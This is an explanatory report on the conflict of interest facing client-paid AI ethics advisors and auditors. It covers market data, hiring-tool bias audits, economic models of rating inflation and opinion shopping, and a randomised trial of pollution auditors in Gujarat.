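# Paid AI ethics advisors and the incentive to reassure their clients

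## Who sells ethics advice on AI, who pays and who relies on it

AI ethics advisors are outside people or firms paid to examine an organisation's AI system, or how the organisation builds and uses it, and judge its ethics and risks. They might check whether a hiring tool treats racial groups alike or whether a chatbot leaks private data. This work is also called AI auditing, responsible-AI consulting and, by the British government, AI assurance. In most engagements, the organisation being examined chooses and pays the advisor. Company audits and most credit ratings work in much the same way. An advisor that depends on fees from the companies it judges has a reason to reach favourable conclusions, and outsiders have to decide how much of its judgment to believe.

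In this report, the advisor is whoever does the judging, whether the contract says consultant, auditor or evaluator. The client is the organisation whose system or conduct is judged. A relying party is anyone else who acts on the finding, such as a customer, investor, insurer, regulator or job applicant. Under the client-pays model, the client both selects and pays the advisor. Reassurance is a finding more favourable than the advisor's own evidence supports, including one that looks good only because someone narrowed the question. The term doesn't cover an honest finding that happens to be favourable.

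### The sellers

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, estimates that the UK has 524 suppliers of AI assurance, with about 12,500 staff and £1.01 billion a year in gross value added (roughly, a firm's sales minus what it buys in). Only 84 of them specialise in assurance, though a government study a year earlier had found only 17 such firms. Another 182 are diversified firms that sell it alongside other products or services, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and built the checks in-house. The largest group, 225 firms or more than two in five, consists of AI developers. The count includes no universities or non-profits.

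DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes independent providers as a relatively small part of this market and calls the quality of what they sell "currently unclear". DSIT's 2024 report projected a market of £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued. Ten months later, the roadmap put the figure at £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to AI adoption fall. Both forecasts come from a ministry that wants the market to grow, and neither deserves much weight.

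The best-known sellers are the large accounting and consulting firms. City AM's *Big Four giants eye AI assurance tools* reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services in search of new revenue. Umesh's *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use* (2026) describes a single package that combines advice on how to govern AI with assurance over the result. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body in England and Wales, also sees an opportunity, but its *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025) quotes a consultant, Tim Gordon, asking, "What are we actually assuring for or against?"

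Specialist start-ups are much smaller. ORCAA, founded by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, describes itself in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) as a consultancy that helps organisations find and manage the risks of predictive models, with an emphasis on fairness and discrimination. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) surveyed ORCAA and two similar firms, Eticas and BABL AI, in *AI auditing*. The three sell bias tests, risk assessments and help with legal compliance, and have worked for technology companies, US states and the cities of Barcelona and Amsterdam.

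Law firms sell compliance reviews and legal defence. Luminos.Law, in the same survey, works for large technology companies and markets much of its output as "privileged and confidential", so the survey could include little about what the work achieves. Foxglove, a non-profit, instead takes up cases for content moderators, warehouse workers and others subject to algorithms. Its campaigning helped to overturn the use of the algorithm that had graded British school-leavers' exams.

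A non-profit may be working for the company it assesses. Google commissioned Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that consults for companies, to assess its celebrity face-recognition system, and Facebook commissioned it to assess Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Other non-profits choose their own targets and take no clients.

Individual ethicists sell their judgment, and sometimes the use of their names. *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it. One possible signal it lists is hiring ethics experts as consultants and then publicising them. Advisors are not always paid. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of 2019 consisted of unpaid volunteers who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's engineers could ignore.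 Google dissolved it after nine days, under criticism of its membership.

### Where the report goes

The type of seller matters less than who receives the findings. A big consultancy and a lone ethicist can do the same job, and one firm can do several kinds of job, so it helps to sort engagements by recipient.

Managers who buy private advice pick the advisor, pay from their own budget, and decide whether anybody else reads the report. The work may be a policy review, staff training or a frank memo on whether to launch. If a lawyer writes the memo, legal privilege may keep it out of court. An advisor can be blunt when no journalist will see the text, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning whether the advisor was blunt.

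An audit against stated criteria is meant from the start for people besides the client. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) covers a tool made by Eightfold AI, which hired BABL AI and is the addressee of the lead auditor's letter. Eightfold ran the bias tests itself, while BABL AI inspected documents and samples of data, interviewed staff and watched some of the analysis. Too few real applicants had recorded their race, so a language model played the candidates in practice interviews, and only the candidates' names indicated their race. BABL AI gave a "PASS" on all three sections but states that the audit does not certify the tool as free of bias.

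Eightfold AI's *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026) then reports the audit result to customers. It opens by saying the product passed and, to the company's credit, mentions the synthetic data in the same paragraph. Further down, it discloses that the gender figures leave out 1,235 applicants of unknown gender, more than four in ten of the total.

Certificates and ratings reduce a judgment to a mark for public display, which reaches a larger audience than other forms of ethics advice but carries less information. The applicant usually pays the certifier, and the public sees little of the reasoning behind the mark. Some raters of companies sell to investors instead. DSIT's 2024 report found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK. A year later, the national accreditation body was piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard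 for how an organisation manages AI. There is still demand for a badge. In DSIT's focus groups, members of the public judging a technology looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark.

Technical evaluation measures what a model does, including how often it fails, which people it fails, and what dangerous tasks it can perform. The developer's engineering team normally reads the results first and may or may not publish them. Access to the model may influence evaluators more than the fee does. Evaluators who need the developer's continued permission to examine a system are under a pressure called access dependence, which can exist even when they are unpaid. It weighs most on evaluators of the most capable models. Ordinary assurance firms face a similar problem. According to the roadmap, they often struggle to get the information they need, partly because the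 companies they audit fear for their trade secrets.

The labels on all these jobs are unreliable. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published methods for auditing AI within larger systems, found that over half the documents specified no role for the auditor, and that the "audits" looked more like evaluations. Two-thirds of the documents were proposals or concepts, so the finding describes the research literature better than commercial practice. Still, a buyer who reads "audited" may have only test results that were not measured against any standard.

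### Whose interests the advisor serves

The client is an organisation, but the contract is signed by a particular manager, who may have a launch date and a sales target to meet and may expect to change jobs within a few years. According to DSIT's 2024 report, most buyers of AI assurance want it to limit damage to their reputation. A favourable report serves that purpose whether or not the system is sound. An unfavourable one can delay the launch and may be used in a lawsuit as evidence that the company knew about the system's problems.

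The board has more use for bad news than the manager does, if it arrives early enough to act on. Shareholders bear the cost of a scandal that may break after the manager has left. The people the system judges have the most at stake, but they are not party to the contract. Birhane and colleagues found that the three specialist firms' audits were "subordinate to client needs", despite the firms' stated concern with discrimination.

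Some clients may want candid advice. A product head who expects to take the blame for a failure has good reason to pay for the truth, and an engineer may want an outside warning to help win an argument over budget. The incentive to reassure is stronger when the client will use the advisor's report mainly to persuade someone else.

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact means that the client's interests do not influence the advisor's judgment. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable, informed outsider would see no cause to suspect that they do. An advisor who holds shares in the client may still judge impartially, and one whose paperwork shows no conflict may still defer to the client. People who rely on the advice can check only the appearance of independence, so proposals concentrate on that. For instance, *Frontier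 AI Auditing* (2026), a plan for outside assessment of the leading AI developers, recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit.

BABL AI's report to Eightfold states, "The payment of fees is unrelated to the decision rendered." That rules out a bonus for passing. A client that failed might still choose another auditor the next time, and New York's law requires a new audit every year. This concern is about the payment arrangement and is not evidence about BABL AI's conduct.

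Client capture is a lasting bias in an advisor's judgment towards the interests of the clients it depends on. It can happen without a bribe or a conscious lie, because an advisor who hears one side's reasons for years may come to find them reasonable. Opinion shopping means approaching several advisors, or replacing one, to get the most favourable finding. A few exploratory calls can be enough, in which case no one writes the unfavourable report. Cross-selling means selling other services to a client whose conduct the same firm also judges. Deloitte's combined package makes this possible, though offering both services does not show that one team has assessed another's work.

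### A vendor wants a report

A company that sells software for screening job applicants might commission an ethics report to show to employers who like the product but worry about discrimination claims. The vendor chooses the advisor, pays the fee, supplies the data and helps frame the question. Employers receive a summary, and applicants usually receive nothing.

New York requires employers to show a bias audit of their automated hiring tools, but several employers may share one audit if it includes their data. Bloomberg Government's *Workplace AI Vendors, Employers Rush to Set Bias Auditing Bar* reports that vendors such as Harver and HireVue took on the task themselves. Workday, which makes business software, asked the firm Secretariat to analyse its hiring tool and published a summary, *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight*, "to support customer trust". The analysis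 found no evidence of disparate impact. It covered only applications to Workday itself, in the New York area, for the five job profiles that drew the most applicants, and Workday warns that results may differ elsewhere.

The choice of question can decide the result even when nobody alters the data. US regulators use a four-fifths rule, which flags a selection process for scrutiny if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the vendor's tool screens for two jobs, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For the warehouse job it recommends 70 Black applicants and 60 white ones, a ratio of 0.86, which passes. For the finance job it recommends 30 Black applicants and 45 white ones, a ratio of 0.67, which fails. When the two jobs are pooled, the tool has recommended 100 of 200 Black applicants and 105 of 200 white ones, a ratio of 0.95. The vendor can therefore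 get a pass from a report with no false figures.

The vendor pymetrics screens job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined about 4 million real applications, using data that pymetrics supplied voluntarily under an agreement that guaranteed the researchers' independence. It found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.62% of positions. The adverse impact disappeared when all the positions were pooled, as Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains. Pymetrics' own earlier analysis had pooled them, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

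Pymetrics had also paid for an outside audit in 2020, on terms that protected the auditors' independence about as well as the client-pays model allows. As *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* describes, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues took the money as an up-front grant to Northeastern University, kept their test methods from the company beforehand and reserved the right to publish whatever they found. The *Algorithm Audits* page on Wilson's site has the contract, the budget and an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for a competitor of pymetrics. The team concluded that pymetrics "passed". They had tested whether the company's code faithfully ran its own version of the four-fifths test while building each model, while the later study looked at what happened to real applicants once the models were in use, so both findings can be correct. An employer who took "passed"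 to mean that the tool would be fair in every job it screened for would have been wrong about roughly one position in ten.

A client's publicity can overstate what an audit found. After ORCAA audited HireVue's ready-made assessments for graduate and early-career recruits, HireVue announced that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* pointed out that the report contained no analysis of training data or code. In its defence, HireVue said that it and ORCAA had picked a representative case. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of an AI monitoring start-up, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) that turning ORCAA's careful work into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

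Arguments about the vendor's report tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether the advisor gains by pleasing the vendor, which depends on fees, repeat business and the consequences of being caught. The second is whether advisors in that position actually slant their findings. Professional pride or fear for their reputation might keep them honest, and only comparing their findings with the truth can show whether they are. The third is whether an employer reading the summary can tell a deserved pass from an undeserved one. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other two. Even if every advisor were honest, a careful vendor would get little credit for a real pass if employers had no way of knowing that. If employers could easily spot a slanted report, the slanting would do much less harm.

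## What economic theory predicts when the client pays for the verdict

Economists have studied since the early 1980s whether a paid judge gains by pleasing the client. Their models identify what would tempt an advisor who cares about money and what a careful outsider should then believe, though not all of them predict that the advisor will reassure the client. Most were developed with company auditors and credit rating agencies in mind, and they cannot show how AI ethics advisors actually behave.

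### The basic trade-off

Suppose an advisor has found a serious fault in a client's hiring tool and could leave it out of the report. Let V be the profit the advisor expects from the client's future work, and let q be how much a warning raises the chance of losing that work. If the client would leave 60% of the time after a warning and 10% of the time after a clean report, q is 0.5. On average, the advisor gains q × V by falsely reassuring the client.

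It costs the advisor something only if the truth comes out. Let p be the chance of exposure, R the value of the reputation the advisor would lose, and L the damages and penalties it would pay. False reassurance is then profitable when

q × V > p × (R + L)

With q at 0.5 and V at $2 million, the left side is $1 million. If R and L add up to $10 million, the two sides are equal when p is 0.1. Silence is therefore more profitable for the advisor than the warning only if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

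The break-even point depends heavily on the terms. If the advisor also does consulting work for the client and V doubles to $4 million, the advisor profits from silence at any chance of exposure up to 20%. If V stays at $2 million but a clause limiting damages cuts R + L to $4.5 million, the break-even point is 22%.

The hardest number to estimate is p, and for AI ethics it may be very low. The fault has to be real, somebody outside has to notice the harm, and then somebody has to show that the advisor knew. If those chances are 90%, 30% and 20%, p is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 5.4%, and the advisor profits by staying silent. Investors notice when a bond defaults, but a job applicant rejected by a biased tool usually sees no sign of the bias. The researchers who found adverse impact in pymetrics' tool could do so only because the company gave them its data.

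*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models when a credit rater will inflate a rating. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and the rater gets an imperfect signal of its quality. The rater sets a fee and shows the client a proposed rating, and the client pays only if it decides to publish. No client buys a bad rating, so a rater with a bad signal can earn its fee only by calling the investment good. It does so whenever the fee exceeds the expected loss from a damaged reputation, which is the chance that the bad signal is right, times the chance that a bad investment defaults, times the future profits at stake. Large and repeat clients get more inflated ratings because they are worth more to the rater.

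The profit from inflating ratings comes from investors who take them at face value, whom Bolton and colleagues call trusting. Sophisticated investors understand the rater's incentives and ignore a rating they expect to be inflated. An employer with no technical staff, reading a vendor's summary of a bias audit, is probably closer to the trusting kind. The model also assumes that investors can tell, after any default, whether the rater lied. Bolton and colleagues concede that this is "somewhat extreme", and in AI ethics it would greatly overstate the risk of getting caught.

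The formula leaves out conscience. An advisor who hates to mislead people has a reason to be honest even if nobody would ever find out, but with p at 5%, not misleading anyone would have to be worth $500,000 to the advisor in the first example to keep them honest. The formula also assumes that the advisor has found the fault. An advisor who would rather not give bad news can search less carefully, and then there is no lie to expose. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) models a rater whose effort nobody can observe, and finds larger errors when the firm being rated orders the rating than when investors do.

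### How far reputation protects the reader

Auditors and rating agencies have long replied that their reputation is worth more to them than any one client. The classic version of this argument is in DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) and a companion paper of the same year. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out its steps. An auditor learns a client's business in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper. Rival firms therefore bid below cost to win a new client, and the winner recovers the loss by charging more than the work costs in later years. Economists call that later surplus a quasi-rent. It corresponds to V in the formula, and the client can take it away by leaving. But an auditor caught cheating for one client may also lose the surplus on all the others, so the other clients serve as a "collateral bond" for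 its honesty.

A firm with more clients has more to lose by cheating. Suppose all clients are worth the same, q is again 0.5, and exposure would drive away half of the other clients. A firm with five clients risks losing two of them to protect half the value of one, so cheating pays if the chance of exposure is below 25%. A firm with 101 clients risks losing 50, so cheating pays only if that chance is below 1%.

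Simunic and Stein criticized the argument as "essentially mechanistic" and pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. They also found the link between the size of the bond and the auditor's ability to find errors "very vague". DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. A large bond gives the auditor a good reason to report a breach but a weaker reason to look for one.

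A client that matters little to a large accounting firm can matter much more to the local office that audits it, so if fees buy leniency, it should show up there. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined 6,747 American companies audited by the five largest accounting firms. Measured by sales, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of its audited business nationwide, but the average client made up about 8% of the business of the local office that signed the report. The study found that offices were stricter with their larger clients. Among companies in financial trouble, those that mattered most to the local office were more likely to get a formal warning that they might not survive, and large clients in general had less room to adjust their reported earnings. The likely reason is that a failed audit of a big company brings bigger lawsuits and worse publicity.

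Reynolds and Francis's study of American auditors is good evidence against the crude view that clients who pay more get kinder reports. However, it used the auditors' treatment of small clients as the baseline for honest reporting, so it could not detect leniency towards all clients. The auditors also faced expensive lawsuits, which most AI ethics advisors have not yet faced.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, concluded that reputation alone disciplines a rater only if a large enough share of its income comes from something other than rating complex products. A rater that depends on complex products is sometimes too lax, and once it has built a good enough reputation by being accurate, it inflates ratings every time. In support, they showed that the proportion of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA had risen over the previous eight years, other things being equal.

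A good reputation invites abuse partly because a trusted advisor's approval is worth more to clients and a single failure does less damage to public confidence. Suppose one in ten of the tools an honest advisor clears turns out to be faulty, against three in ten for an advisor who clears everything. If the public is 95% sure an advisor is honest and one of its cleared tools fails, Bayes' rule lowers that confidence only to 86%, because honest advisors make mistakes too. If the public had been only 50% sure, its confidence would fall to 25%.

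On this reasoning, the 84 UK suppliers that specialise in AI assurance look more exposed to the incentive to reassure clients than diversified firms do, since their income depends on judging complicated systems. An accounting firm earns most of its money from other work and could lose some of that income in an AI scandal. But it may also sell the client tax or strategy work, which raises V. Neither model shows which effect is larger.

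The value of a reputation also changes with the state of the market. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro tie it to fee income, default rates and the competition to hire analysts. In a two-period version of their model, Bolton and colleagues find that a rater stays honest today only if it cares enough about future profits. If its bad signals are right 90% of the time and bad investments default 20% of the time, it must weight future profits more than 5.6 times as heavily as present ones, since 1 ÷ (0.9 × 0.2) is about 5.6. Advisors have a better reason to be honest in a young market that everyone expects to grow, as AI assurance is now, than in a market near its peak.

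Some theorists think the client-pays model gets too much of the blame. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation can keep client-paid ratings sound, though some distortion remains because clients need not reveal the ratings they buy. They put more of the blame on regulators' reliance on ratings. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) reach a similar view in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. In their model, client-paid raters generally publish useful ratings until regulation attaches a large enough reward to a good one, such as lower capital requirements for a bank that holds the rated asset. A good rating is then worth buying even if nobody believes it. The same could happen to AI audits if a legislature gave companies a legal defence for passing one.

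### Opinion shopping among honest advisors

A client can mislead the public even if every advisor it approaches is honest. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 hiring tools are faulty, and that an honest advisor clears 20% of the faulty tools and 90% of the sound ones.

If each vendor hires one advisor and publishes any clean report, advisors clear 60 of the 300 faulty tools (20%) and 630 of the 700 sound ones (90%). Of the 690 tools with clean reports, 60 (8.7%) are faulty.

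Now suppose each vendor can try up to three advisors, stops at the first clean report and publishes only that one. The second advisor sees the 240 faulty tools that drew a warning from the first and clears 20% of them, or 48. The third sees the remaining 192 and clears about 38. Nearly all the sound tools also get a clean report.

| | Faulty tools cleared (of 300) | Sound tools cleared (of 700) |
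|---|---|---|
| First advisor | 60 | 630 |
| Second advisor | 48 | 63 |
| Third advisor | 38.4 | 6.3 |
| Total | 146.4 | 699.3 |

There are now 845.7 clean reports, and 146.4 of them are for faulty tools. A tool with a clean report therefore has a 17.3% chance of being faulty, about double what it was. Almost half of the faulty tools now have a clean report, up from a fifth. Either way, an employer sees one favourable report by a competent and honest advisor.

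If every vendor hired all three advisors and published all three reports, employers would learn far more. Three clean reports would mean a 0.5% chance of a fault, while one clean report and two warnings would mean an 86% chance. In the second case, a vendor shopping for a favorable verdict would publish only the clean report.

The calculation assumes that the advisors' mistakes are independent. If all three ran the same test on the same vendor-supplied data, they would miss the same faults, so the vendor would gain nothing by shopping and the figure would stay at 8.7%. A vendor would hire 2.4 advisors on average if its tool were faulty and 1.1 if it were sound, so high fees would discourage shopping, though not exploratory phone calls to advisors.

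In 2009 Skreta and Veldkamp built a theory of credit ratings on this effect to explain why ratings had become inflated only recently, although issuers had been paying for them since the 1970s. In their account, each rater gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value, and the issuer picks which to show. Raters nearly agree about a simple asset, so the issuer gains little by choosing. As assets become more complex, the forecasts spread out and the highest one lies further above the truth. On average, the highest of three independent forecasts is too high by about 0.85 of the raters' typical error (one standard deviation). That is 1.7 points if the typical error is 2 points, and 8.5 points if it is 10.

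The theory depends on investors not accounting for the selection. Investors who knew about the shopping would mark down the published rating. In the hiring example, they would use 17.3% instead of 8.7%. The higher figure is accurate on average but unfair to a vendor whose only advisor gave it a clean report.

AI ethics looks like the complex case. Advisors disagree about what to test and which standard to apply, so a client can choose the advisor likely to give the most favorable verdict. Their disagreement isn't evidence that any of them has compromised its judgment to please the client.

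More competition among raters may not help. Bolton and colleagues found that two honest raters serve investors worse than one, because a client can discard the less flattering rating. If raters are inflating anyway, a second one adds nothing. Competition helps when it makes raters honest who would otherwise inflate, but in their model this can happen only if few investors are trusting. Requiring every client to buy both ratings would work better than having either a single rater or two competing ones. The model covers at most two raters, and its ranking of one above two depends on there being enough trusting investors to exploit. The results still count against assuming that a larger assurance industry will be more truthful.

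Bolton and colleagues also considered making clients pay before they see the rating. In the model this ends ratings inflation, since the rater no longer earns more for a good rating, but the client can still hide a bad one unless the law requires its publication. A rater who has already been paid also has less reason to work hard. An up-front fee would reduce inflation less in practice than in the model, because the client could still hire a different rater the next year.

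### What a sceptical reader can learn

Now suppose that everyone who relies on an advisor's reports knows the advisor's incentives and reads each report with suspicion. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an advisor with a stake in the outcome can still communicate. Applied to AI, the advisor knows how sound a tool is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reader decides how far to trust it. The reader wants trust to match soundness, while the advisor wants it to be higher by an amount b, which the reader knows. The advisor can claim anything without penalty, and nobody can check.

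Exact scores are useless under these conditions. If readers believed them, an advisor with a bias b of 0.1 would score a tool worth 0.5 at 0.6. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, the advisor would add 0.2 to compensate, and soon the scores would mean nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that the advisor can credibly report only which of several broad bands the tool falls into. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found and corrected mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands.

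In the standard textbook case, every level of soundness from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, so they mind large errors much more than small ones. The advisor wants readers to trust a tool by an amount b more than it deserves. If b is 0.1, the most informative report possible has two grades, divided at 0.3. Readers assume the average of each band, which is 0.15 for the low grade and 0.65 for the high one. An advisor whose tool is worth exactly 0.3 would like readers to trust it at 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both averages, so it has no reason to prefer either grade. Below 0.3 it prefers the low grade, and above 0.3 the high one. If b is 0.05, the report can have three grades. If b is 0.25 or more, the advisor can't tell readers anything they will believe.

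A bare "pass" that covers everything from adequate to excellent may be the most a suspicious reader could believe. Readers are right on average, but some vendors lose. For example, a vendor may have an excellent tool worth 0.95 that readers trust at only 0.65. Such vendors would benefit from an advisor whose interests were closer to the reader's, because a report can convey more when those interests are closer.

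Ethics findings can usually be checked, at least partly. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts the Sobel and Crawford approach with an older one in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Under the older approach, readers should take silence as bad news, which pushes all but the worst clients to publish. But this works only if readers know there is something to withhold, and nobody outside knows about a report that a vendor quietly commissioned and shelved. Kartik's own model falls between the two approaches. Lying is possible but costly, so people exaggerate, and many cases get the top grade though not all of them deserve it.

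### Advisors who gain by finding problems

A car mechanic has the opposite incentive from a credit rater. The owner can't tell whether the gearbox needs replacing and has to ask the person who would be paid to replace it. Darby and Karni called services of this kind "credence goods" in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, define them as goods and services where the expert knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. Experts can cheat by selling too much treatment, selling too little, or charging for work they didn't do. The buyer may never find out, since a car can run well after a repair whether or not it needed one.

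An expert's incentive to misdiagnose depends on which diagnosis earns the most. In the models Dulleck and Kerschbamer review, an expert who earns the same margin on a small repair as on a large one has no reason to misdiagnose. An AI ethics advisor who sells only the assessment is in roughly the same position on repairs, but one who also sells monitoring software, staff training or a governance programme earns more if the assessment turns up problems.

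The trade-off changes if the advisor also sells the remedy. Let M be the profit on the remedy, and s the added chance of selling it after a warning. The advisor now gains q × V minus s × M by keeping quiet about a real fault. If M is $1.5 million and s is 0.4, silence forgoes $600,000 in expected profit, so the gain from it falls from $1 million to $400,000. The break-even chance of exposure falls from 10% to 4%. If M were $3 million, the forgone profit would be $1.2 million, and the advisor would do better to give the warning even if the tool were sound. Theorists make a related argument about proxy advisors, who tell shareholders how to vote and may gain from controversy.

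Cross-selling can push an advisor either way, depending on what else it sells. An annoyed client can cancel tax advice or strategy work, so selling those services adds to the pressure to reassure. Selling remedies for the faults in the report adds to the pressure to alarm. A firm that sells remedies and also issues a public verdict can profit from both alarm and reassurance by giving the managers a long private list of faults, selling them the controls, and then publishing a clean finding. The managers may have paid for repairs they didn't need, while outsiders see only the clean finding. Selling the repairs also gives the firm another reason to publish a clean finding, since a bad one would reflect on its own work.

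Second opinions also have opposite effects in the two cases because different people rely on the answer. A car owner who asks three mechanics protects himself against an unnecessary repair, while a vendor who asks three advisors and publishes the most favorable opinion deceives its customers.

### When the client wants the truth

A client has good reason to pay for candid advice if it will bear the loss from a wrong decision. Suppose a company is considering launching a tool that would earn $5 million if it is sound and lose $20 million if it is faulty, and the chance of a fault is 30%. Without advice, launching would lose $2.5 million on average (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −2.5), so the company would shelve the tool.

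Now the company privately hires the honest advisor from the shopping example and launches only after a clean report. The chance that the tool is sound and gets a clean report is 63%, and the chance that it is faulty and gets one anyway is 6%. The launch plan is worth 0.63 × 5 − 0.06 × 20, or $1.95 million. The company should be willing to pay up to that much for honest advice, and nothing for an advisor who clears everything.

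The result depends on who bears the harm. Suppose that rejected applicants bear most of it, so a faulty tool costs the company only $1 million. Launching without advice is now worth $3.2 million on average. Even after a warning, a launch would still make a small profit on average, because the company gains so much if the warning is mistaken. The company would therefore launch whatever the advisor found, so private advice is worth nothing to it. It might still pay well for a favourable report to show its customers. With these figures, a warning would change the decision only if a faulty tool cost the company at least about $1.5 million.

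Simunic and Stein credit Dopuch and Simunic with the point that senior managers value an audit partly because it helps them control their own organisation and partly because it makes them credible to outsiders. A company may want both benefits from a single engagement with an ethics advisor, who could provide them by writing a frank memo for the board and a gentler summary for the public.

Private advice also changes the advisor's side of the formula. The client can watch what happens after the launch, so it is much more likely than an outsider to discover that the advisor hid a fault, and it will probably then take its business elsewhere. This raises p and gives the advisor a reason to be honest to keep the client's future fees. The incentive is weaker if the manager who hired the advisor will have left before the fault is discovered.

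## Experiments on auditors and advisors with conflicts of interest

It is hard to test whether advisors give in to these temptations, because in most markets nobody knows what a truthful report would have contained. Economists could test this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second person could repeat auditors' measurements of factory smoke and waste water.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

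In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited in three seasons, sampled the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. To limit the conflict of interest, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, capped each audit team at 15 plants a year, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

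By 2009 the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. Auditors and plants told researchers that as little as 10,000 would buy a report. At those prices many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

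Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
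- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges back-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

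Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning and the regulator never saw the results, so these visits show what auditors did when they didn't expect anyone to check their work.

The legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, so some were probably writing down a plausible legal number to save the cost of sampling, whether or not the plant exceeded the limit.

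| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, across eight pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the last two rows show that auditors were still distorting some readings. The improvement wasn't due to recruiting better firms. Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant in the new system than at one in the old. A stricter version of this comparison, which checked each reading against its back-check, found a difference in the same direction, but it had far less data and the result could be due to chance.

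About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The 0.21 estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

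The way the regulator enforced the limits explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 50% over the limit. A truthful audit gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator would act on it.

### Which part of the reform worked

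The trial cannot show which part of the package mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Testing each part alone would have taken many more plants than the two regions had. Some parts would also have been pointless alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a central fund would not have stopped them from shopping for a lenient one. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the sampling, and higher pay without back-checks would have let them keep the extra money without doing the sampling. In the earlier trade-off formula, random assignment removes the client's power to take its business elsewhere, while back-checks raise the chance of exposure.

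When auditors under the new system began to be paid for accuracy, at the start of the second year, the pollution levels they reported jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was no such jump under the old system. This evidence rests on timing rather than random assignment, so something else could have changed at the same moment. Duflo and colleagues also offer tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at old-system plants soon after a back-check on one of their clients, perhaps because they realised that their reports on those plants could be checked too.

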